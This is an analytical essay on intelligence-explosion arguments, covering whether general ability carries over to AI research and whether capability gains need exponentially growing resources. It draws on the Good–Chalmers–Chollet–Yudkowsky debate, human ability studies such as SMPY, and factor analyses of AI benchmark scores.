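# Does general ability carry over to AI research, and does capability growth need exponentially growing resources?

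## The two claims and their terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until machines are far more capable than humans. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since the late 1950s, and many forecasts of fast AI progress still depend on some version of it. The argument for it rests on two claims. The first is that general ability carries over to AI research, so a system with more of it would also be better at that research. General ability means whatever makes a person or system do better across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AI research is the work of making AI systems better, including ideas, code, experiments, training and evaluation. The second claim is that capability can keep rising without each step needing many times more resources than the last, whether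 computing power, researchers, data, money, energy or time.

Either claim could be true without the other. A very able system might be an excellent AI researcher in a field where each advance takes ten times the resources of the last. Or advances might take few resources, but general ability might be of little use in finding them.

### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

The classic version comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine" (quoted in Stafforini, *Irving John Good*). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, gives the fuller argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of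 any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's definition includes carry-over. Machine design is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at machine design. But forecasters have to judge machines that do better than their predecessors on many tasks and may or may not do better at machine design, and the definition doesn't help with those. In that passage, Good supported the claim about resources only with the word "unquestionably".

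An earlier essay, Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, does roughly compare the costs of the steps. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and better. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. The cost therefore rises steeply up to the human level and hardly at all beyond it, and Good gave little reason for the change. In a note he allowed that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred other explanations,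 such as the size of head that a human body can carry. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. It starts with a designer, human or artificial, and the first system more intelligent than both its designer and any human. The gap in intelligence between designer and system is δ. If every system in the series can build a successor that beats it by at least δ, enough steps lead to a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on this condition, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis and stated as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.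 The thesis only has to hold for some class of systems, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If intelligence grows by 10 per cent a generation, it reaches more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations.

Chalmers listed ways the thesis could fail, and each bears on one of the two claims. If more intelligent systems are not reliably better designers, general ability does not carry over to AI research. If intelligence has an upper limit, or if a 10 per cent increase leads to only 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after, the problem is one of resources, because the same effort produces a smaller gain each time.

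Chalmers's evidence in favour is slight. He argued that small differences in design capacity among people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who designed the computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the explosion argument, gives two replies, according to a *Summary* of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. First, one case from the early days of computing cannot show that growth would continue. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at design, so the example concerns design capacity and doesn't establish its link with intelligence. Both replies seem right, though Chalmers sought only a *prima facie* case.

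François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have debated both claims. Chollet denies both. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that the intelligence of one human in one lifetime "cannot design intelligence", because otherwise some of the billions of people who have lived would have done so. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, but thinks such an AI will be no more able than a single person to build an AI more intelligent than itself. He added that people with very high IQs do not achieve in proportion to their scores. Chollet had argued earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless it received exponentially growing resources, much as he thinks science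 needs exponentially growing effort to make linear progress.

Yudkowsky defends both claims, more cautiously in some places than in others. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats the return on reinvested cognitive work as an open quantitative problem, though he expects it to be high. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), he answers Chollet's essay almost line by line. He argues that human brains differ from one another far less than possible minds do, so the best human performance sets no bound on machines. This argument addresses a claim of impossibility, but it provides no estimate of how well any particular machine would do at AI research or what resources it would need.

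### Exponential resource requirements and the problem of scale

A resource requirement is exponential when each equal step in capability requires a constant multiple of the resources needed for the previous step. The table shows capability under three rules as resources, R, grow tenfold at a time.

| Resources R | Capability = log₁₀(R) | Capability = √R | Capability = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
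| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

Only the logarithmic rule meets the definition. Going from 0 to 1 takes 9 extra units of resources, from 1 to 2 takes 90, and from 2 to 3 takes 900. Returns also diminish under the square-root rule, but much more gently. A capability of 10 takes 100 units, 20 takes 400 and 30 takes 900, so equal steps require 100, 300 and 500 extra units. Each step requires more than the last, but the ratio between successive steps shrinks towards one. People who say that progress "needs exponential resources" often mean only that returns diminish, but the two conditions lead to very different forecasts.

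The verdict also depends on the scale used for capability. Taking the logarithm of the square-root column gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Each tenfold increase in resources now adds the same half-point, so the requirement has become exponential although the system has not changed. The same happens with any power law. If capability is R raised to some power a, its logarithm is a times log R, which is a straight line when plotted against log R. Rescaling can also remove an exponential requirement, since raising 10 to the power of each entry in the logarithmic column gives R itself. Chalmers acknowledged this problem for his own argument, remarking that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

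According to the *Summary*, Thorstad holds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess players measure strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of ten to one and an 800-point lead to a hundred to one. A program that gains a fixed number of points with each doubling of its computing power therefore multiplies its odds against a given opponent by a fixed factor each time. Its resource requirement is exponential when strength is measured in Elo points, but follows a power law when strength is measured in odds.

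In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad reasonably asks that any singularity hypothesis specify the quantity that is supposed to grow. Choosing a quantity just because it grows fast is not enough. The number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

It is better to use units that mean something outside the test. A percentage of correct answers stops at 100, and how much ability each extra point represents depends on how many hard questions the examiners wrote. Elo points only predict results between players. But people care about hours of skilled work replaced, money saved and the date at which a given result arrives, whatever scale the tester uses. One commenter on the *Summary* accepts that "intelligence" is too loose for tight arguments and proposes the price of a researcher-year equivalent,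 which is the cost of getting machines to do the work that one researcher does in a year. This is close to the right unit for a question about AI research, but ten times as many researcher-years may not bring ten times as many findings. The time until the next improvement is the closest, because it doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

### The reinvestment factor

The reinvestment factor, k, is the amount of further improvement in AI that one unit of improvement produces when it is put back into AI research. With k = 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the first unit, never passes 2. The gains in Chalmers's example also halve each round, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, and end with a system about 21 per cent better than the first. With k = 1, every round adds one unit, so ten rounds bring 10 units and fifty bring 50.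 With k = 1.1, ten rounds bring about 16 units and fifty bring more than 1,100.

Yudkowsky took the letter k from reactor physics, where it is the average number of neutrons to which one neutron gives rise through fission. In the first human-made critical reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the same arithmetic applies. Whether growth sustains itself depends on k, and how fast it happens depends on the length of a round. Rounds are long when improvements have to wait for new chip factories, but can be short when they only require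 changes to software.

He describes a scenario for each range of k. In the "fizzle", with k below one, millions of artificial John von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one would, and AI never replaces most skilled human labour. In the "combustion", with k slightly above one, AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "explosion", with k well above one and short rounds, a single system rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware and gets far ahead before anyone has built a new factory.

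The fizzle depends on an exponential resource requirement, but that requirement alone does not lead to it. Suppose capability is the base-10 logarithm of all the work that has gone into a system, so a thousand units of work give a capability of 3. If the system then contributes 3 units of work of its own, the total is 1,003 and capability rises to 3.001, after which it barely grows. Suppose instead that each point of capability multiplies the system's research output by ten, so that a system at 3 contributes 1,000 units. The total doubles to 2,000, then to 4,000, and capability climbs by 0.3 every round without slowing. In both cases, each added point of capability requires ten times as much total work, but the cases differ in how much research that point yields. Economists express this trade-off exactly in their growth models.

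The value of k can also change over time. In Chollet's 2012 model, an AI's discoveries speed up its later work, but each discovery is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling. Its speed stops improving while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its rate of progress falls towards zero. If its resources grow by about the same factor each time, its progress is linear. Chollet grants that the early part of the curve could look exponential if enough large discoveries remain. This is a considerable concession, because nobody knows how much of the curve lies ahead.

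The constant factor is the weak point. Chollet supports it with a simulation of a research field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each takes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that a fixed amount of effort allows. On average, the first collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He reads this as an exponential decline, but that would keep the ratio from one researcher to the next constant, and here it rises from 0.39 to 0.79. The figures are much closer to a square-root law, under which the second researcher would collect about 332 points and the third about 255. So while many valuable discoveries remain, his simulation produces the gentler kind of diminishing returns, and he assumes the exponential kind. Chollet did say that his model needed testing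 against data, and told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog".

### Whether "general ability" means anything

All of this assumes that one system can have more general ability than another. Chollet denies this in a 2017 essay, writing that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". His reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

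An example with three coin flips shows why the theorem is true. Of the eight possible sequences, two begin with two heads. One ends in heads and the other in tails, so a forecaster who has seen two heads will be right in one case and wrong in the other, whichever result they predict. The same holds after any other beginning, and for sequences of any length. If every sequence is equally likely, past results give no information about future ones, and no rule for learning from them can be better than another. Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

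Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's text that the actual world is full of regularities, and that a method that picks up many kinds of regularity will do well in many parts of it. He illustrates this with two forecasters predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The other uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip after M heads and N tails. This is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.

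If the coin really does land heads 73 per cent of the time, nobody can beat the fixed guess, but Laplace's rule gets close within a dozen flips or so and very close after a couple of hundred. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the fixed guess still gives tails a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.93, while Laplace's rule again approaches the right figure. Even with a fair coin, Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than a forecaster who says 50–50 from the start. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one half, whereas a person would see the pattern and predict the next flip with confidence. Laplace's rule therefore does well in a wider range of the environments that the world is likely to produce than the fixed guess does, and a human does well in a wider range still.

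Inborn specialisation does not change this order. Chollet asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, given how much it assumes about hands and eyes. Yudkowsky answers that a brain with such expectations might resemble the fixed guess, but might equally resemble a Laplace forecaster that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. This forecaster also begins at 0.73, but after a thousand flips of the coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate has fallen to 0.13 and is still falling.

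The coin example answers the objection based on the no-free-lunch theorem. "More general" has a clear meaning once the comparison is restricted to problems that occur, and no result about averages over all conceivable problems counts against it. But the example does not show how hard the next gain in generality would be. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post that also calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, raises the possibility that wide generality is very hard to produce. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go and surpassed all human play in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. AI research lacks these advantages, and Yudkowsky concedes that someone could argue against extending the result beyond Go.

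The coin example also doesn't imply that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Its forecasters are easy to rank because each can do nearly everything that the one below it can. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper from February 2026, rejects the "linear model" in which every intelligent being has a place on one scale from less to more intelligent. If AI systems have a different profile of strengths from people, a very capable system may fail at something obvious, and a high IQ test score doesn't justify inferring broad ability beyond the test.

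Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated his argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. The restated argument requires only a capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Programming skill might be one. A system with that skill could start the loop without being generally able, and the question would then be whether other abilities, such as doing science, improve along with it. Chalmers thought that many probably would, but he called the extent of the correlation an open question and warned that abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in artificial systems.

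## General ability and scientific achievement in people

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at very different ones too. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at mental arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their head. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites meta-analyses in which narrowly defined abilities correlate at 0.53 to 0.64 on average. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. Psychologists have followed thousands of people for decades to find out whether those who score well on such tests also do better research.

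### The general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which he called g. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a way to find a few unobserved variables that would reproduce a table of correlations. Suppose six tests correlate with one another at 0.5. A single variable that correlates at 0.71 with every test reproduces the table, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In real tables, verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial tests, so most psychologists use a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top and verbal, mathematical and spatial ability below it.

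The general factor summarizes the correlations between tests, but the correlations alone cannot identify their cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without any general cause. If the brain contained 100 small, independent processes and each test drew on 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25 processes and correlate at about 0.5, as in the example above. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow during childhood.

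If a single property of the brain underlies all the test scores, improving it would raise them all. On Thomson's account, improving one process would raise scores on only half the tests, and each only slightly, so a large gain in general ability would require improving many processes.

### Scores at 13 and careers in science

The most direct evidence on research comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests don't distinguish well among very able children because they are too easy, so Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam for students four or five years older. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, by Lubinski and Benbow (2006), who directed the study after Stanley, describes five cohorts totaling more than 5,000 people.

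Among children who scored at least 500 on either the mathematical or the verbal part of the test (about the top 1 in 200), 30 per cent had earned a doctorate 20 years later. Among those who scored at least 700 (about the top 1 in 10,000), 50 per cent had. The higher score was about fifty times rarer, but the doctorate rate was less than twice as high. However, doctorates are an imprecise measure of research ability, because the count includes degrees in law and medicine.

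Rarer achievements are more informative. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed 320 people from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability and found that they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) gives later results for this sample and a similar one that Duke University recruited.

| Accomplishment | Usual rate in the United States | SMPY sample (320 people) | Duke sample (259 people) |
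|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science and technology | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 1% | 15% | 9% |

A modest correlation between ability and achievement can make a large difference at the extremes, so these rates may be consistent with the weak correlations that other researchers find. A meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite puts the correlation between ability and creative achievement in science at 0.19, though it relies mainly on a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and it leaves out gifted samples. If ability and inventiveness both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.19, about 5 per cent of people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability should be in the top 1 per cent of the population for inventiveness. A correlation of about 0.34 would produce the 15 per cent in the table.

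Some psychologists have proposed that extra ability stops helping above a threshold. According to Lubinski and Benbow, a fair test needs large samples, exams hard enough to separate the most able, achievements rare enough to separate the most successful, and enough time for careers to develop. They divided more than 2,300 SMPY members, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by their scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was well ahead of the bottom quarter in doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (2005), Wai, Lubinski and Benbow had examined similar outcomes, including tenure at leading universities, among 1,243 boys and 732 girls.

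Access to education cannot be the whole reason that people with high test scores achieve more in science. High scores help students get into good graduate schools, which provide training, equipment and contacts. To test whether this explains the difference, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared people with the same level of degree. Their sample was 1,586 people, again from the top 1 per cent. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the maths score at 13.

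SMPY's website lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified" (SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022)), but all five come from the same research programme, so they are not independent tests. Wai and Brown reach a similar conclusion from a wider literature. Several of the studies that found a threshold were small, they disagreed about where it lies, and larger studies did not find one. Wai has worked with SMPY's directors, so their review is not fully independent either. SMPY's participants were volunteers, and SMPY provided advanced teaching as well as studying them, so some of their later success may be due to the teaching.

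General ability is only part of what these tests measure. In a group of 563 SMPY members, mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of creative work they had produced by 48, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.5 per cent. People with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, and those with science and technology publications tended to be strong in all three. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) found a similar pattern in 2,409 people. The sum of their two SAT scores was related to how much they achieved, and the difference between the scores was related to whether they achieved it in science or in the arts.

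### Inventors and job performance

Finland provides evidence from outside talent searches because nearly all young men there take ability tests for military service. *The Social Origins of Inventors* links these scores to patents and family income. Sons of richer fathers were much more likely to become inventors, even though Finnish education is free through university. Much of that gap disappeared after adjusting for the parents' education and the son's own IQ. IQ also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. The result held in comparisons between brothers, which makes family background a less likely explanation.

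Industrial psychologists can study job performance in much larger samples than are available for invention, because nearly everyone works and few people invent anything. Their standard figure long came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who estimated in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) that general mental ability correlates at 0.51 with job performance. They reported higher correlations for more complex jobs, from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the overall figure to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), which lowers the share of variation in performance that differences in ability account for from about 26 per cent to about 10 per cent.

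The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat range restriction. An employer that hires only high scorers never sees how low scorers would have done the job, and the correlation between scores and performance is weaker among the people it hires than among all applicants. Schmidt and Hunter adjusted their figures upwards to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment was too large, because many of the original studies tested existing employees who were hired without the test. The lower figure is safer to use. Even at that figure, ability is one of the better single predictors of job performance, but most of the data are supervisors' ratings, which measure something very different from scientific discovery.

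### Why practice does not spread

Practice at one task mostly doesn't help with others, even if people who do well at one tend to do well at the others. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The participants' estimates improved a great deal for the rectangles they had practised on, but much less for larger areas and other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that it shares elements with the old one.

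Later research has largely agreed. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme published a meta-analysis of 87 publications on working-memory training. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis of chess lessons for schoolchildren found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation in academic and cognitive skills. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group an equally engaging activity, so the gain may have come from novelty and attention. Sala and Gobet's 2017 review of chess, music and memory training found smaller effects in the better-designed studies.

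This is compatible with the evidence that ability predicts performance in many fields. Suppose Anna learns any subject at two units an hour and Ben learns at one. After 100 hours each of chess and algebra, Anna has 200 units in both and Ben has 100 in both, so their chess results correctly predict who is better at algebra. If Ben then spends another 100 hours on chess, he catches up with Anna, but his algebra does not improve. Chess skill predicts algebra skill because both reflect learning speed, which practising chess does not change.

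Lubinski and Benbow report that children in SMPY's summer courses who had scored 500 or more on the SAT could learn a full year's high-school course in three weeks, and that those who had scored 700 or more could learn at least twice as much in that time.

Long and varied education is a partial exception to the rule. In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Psychologists still dispute whether this is a gain in general ability or in the particular skills that schools teach and IQ tests measure. Either way, the studies of memory training and chess show that narrow practice has narrow effects, but they do not rule out wider gains from more varied training.

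### Chollet's argument from IQ

Chollet accepts that IQ predicts success over most of its range but thinks it stops doing so near the top. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he writes that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. He adds that many of the most important scientists scored in the 120s or 130s. Richard Feynman reported 126 and James Watson 124, the same range as "legions of mediocre scientists". About 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and he doubts that many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

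His examples mostly reflect how many people there are at each level. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16 points, which roughly reproduces his figure of 50,000 people above 170, about 750 million people have an IQ between 120 and 140, or 15,000 for every one above 170. Even if each person above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still have 15 great discoverers for every one in the higher group.

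Range restriction explains why IQ seems to matter so little among scientists. Suppose IQ and scientific achievement correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and there is no threshold above which extra IQ stops helping, but only people with an IQ above 120 become scientists. The average scientist then has an IQ of about 128. The standard deviation of IQ among scientists is 6.6 points instead of 16, and the correlation between IQ and achievement falls to about 0.23. An extra 16 points still go with half a standard deviation more achievement, as in the whole population. But scientists differ much less in IQ, so other causes, such as persistence, choice of problem and luck, account for a larger share of the differences in their achievement.

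These calculations show that we would expect examples like Chollet's even if greater ability kept helping at every level. They can't show that it does, but the SMPY results are better evidence for that. Nearly everyone in the top 1 in 10,000 had an estimated IQ of about 160 or more, and as a group they achieved more in their jobs and in creative work than the rest of the top 1 per cent. This contradicts a cut-off at 130, at least for achievements such as patents and tenure. No study has enough Nobel laureates to repeat the comparison for discoveries like Watson's.

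Research on pay gives Chollet some support. A study summarised in PsyBlog's *Top Earners Have Lower IQs Than Those Earning Less* found that the link between ability and earnings levels off at about one standard deviation above average. But pay depends on occupation and bargaining position as well as the quality of a person's work, so it is a poor guide to scientific achievement.

He is also right that most people with exceptional ability don't achieve anything exceptional. Of the 320 people in the SMPY sample, 85 per cent had no patent and 76 per cent had no peer-reviewed publication. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, gives the example of William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Barak writes that people who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them.

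Chollet also claims that people of exceptional intelligence do not have "proportionally exceptional" power or attainment, which is harder to assess. Test designers set IQ scores by rank to fit a bell curve around 100. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 170 does not mean 31 per cent more intelligence than an IQ of 130. Without units of intelligence, nobody can say how much achievement would be proportionate.

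### One brain design

Yudkowsky holds that people differ far less than possible minds do. His reason, given in MIRI's reply, is that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the individual genes much. So nearly everyone has the complex adaptations that survive. Albert Einstein had a slightly different version of the same brain design that other people have. He could not have had a large piece of mental machinery that they lack, and his brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than theirs. If people do differ this little, machines could still benefit from extra ability even if the most able humans did not.

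The reasoning behind a bound based on human differences would also lead to false conclusions if applied to other species. The most intelligent chimpanzees do not build rockets, so an observer who knew only chimpanzees might conclude that no primate could reach the Moon, but humans have done so.

Brain measurements are consistent with only small physical differences between people of different ability. Yudkowsky (2013) took the correlation between brain size and IQ to be about 0.3. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) conclude from a meta-analysis of more than 26,000 people, *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations*, that the most reasonable estimates are in the mid-0.20s. At a correlation of 0.25, differences in brain volume account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ, and people four standard deviations above average in IQ would have brains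 about one standard deviation, or roughly 10 per cent, larger than average.

Yudkowsky cites John von Neumann, who did major work in mathematics, physics, economics and computing, as evidence about whether greater ability requires far more resources. Von Neumann did not need a much larger brain than his colleagues to outperform them, so large differences in intellectual output among humans do not seem to require large differences in hardware. This counts against the idea that every step up in ability must multiply the physical resources needed, but only within the human range and only for the resources needed to run a brain. Von Neumann's combination of genes and upbringing was also extremely rare, and nobody knows what resources it would take to find a comparable improvement on purpose.

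### From people to machines

Differences between people support the claim that general ability carries over to AI research, at least within the range that psychologists have studied. People with more general ability are more likely to produce research, and the advantage continues well into the top 1 per cent. If engineers could give a machine more of whatever separates the top quarter of that 1 per cent from the bottom quarter, they would have good reason to expect it to do better research.

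A machine's test scores do not show whether it has the general ability that the same scores would indicate in a person. The SAT was informative about 12-year-olds partly because few of them had formally studied algebra, so they had to reason their way to answers that older students had learned how to find. A language model trained on textbooks and old exams may reach the same score through a different mixture of knowledge and reasoning. Barak noted that an algorithm had outperformed most people on IQ tests, yet nobody considered it a scientist. The evidence on practice also suggests that training on one kind of test question could raise a model's score without improving its other abilities, just as extra chess practice did not improve Ben's algebra.

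Yudkowsky argues that people occupy too small a part of the range of possible minds to set an upper bound on machines. If so, his own side can't use human data to show how steeply research output rises beyond the human range. The gains that SMPY found between the top 1 per cent and the top 1 in 10,000 might continue, accelerate or level off there.

The human studies are least informative about the resources that progress requires. They compare people who worked in the same decades, with similar laboratories and the same earlier discoveries to build on. The more able scientists make more of the available discoveries, or make them sooner. The studies cannot show how much harder the next discoveries would become if every scientist were that able.

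## Test scores across AI models

Researchers can repeat Spearman's exercise with AI models in place of people by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. It is much less clear whether models with high general scores are also good at AI research, because few models have scores on both, and the scores could rise together for reasons other than carry-over.

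### How one factor comes out of a table

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores to get a single number per model. The weights are set so that these numbers account for as much of the variation in the table as possible. These numbers form the first component, and the second component does the same for the variation that remains.

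If every pair of n benchmarks correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. For ten unrelated benchmarks, that is 10 per cent, the same share as any single benchmark. It rises to 55 per cent if they correlate at 0.5 and 76 per cent if they correlate at 0.73. Factor analysis is similar but is meant to account only for the variation that the benchmarks share.

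Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a strong general factor does not mean that the models are good at many things. Models that are weak at everything could also produce a strong factor, as long as the better ones among them were better at everything.

### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors described the results best, which they interpreted as comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31 per cent), and reasoning (17 per cent). The statistical fit was poor, which is unsurprising with barely more models than tasks. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a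 correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a far larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. However, nine of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, and none involved programming. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, but many of the remaining models were adapted from the same few base models, so the sample is less varied than 591 unrelated models would be.

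In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied about 100 public models and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance on standard benchmarks. Scores on these fairly simple tests also predicted how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. This second result is closer to evidence of carry-over, because the agent tasks were not among the tests that defined the components.

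Later studies disagree on whether a single factor explains most of the variance in models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same share for eight tests in Danish. But *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found several distinct skills across 60 models and 44 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can recover the structure of abilities only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones, and a few similar tests are more likely to produce a single factor than 44 varied ones.

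Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how recent models rank on pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on a second coding benchmark would.

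Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component of models' benchmark scores explains only about half the variance, but every benchmark has a positive weight on it. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it tend to do well on agent tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

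### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned this pattern into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 27 per cent, one at 150 50 per cent, and one at 170 88 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best fit the observed scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

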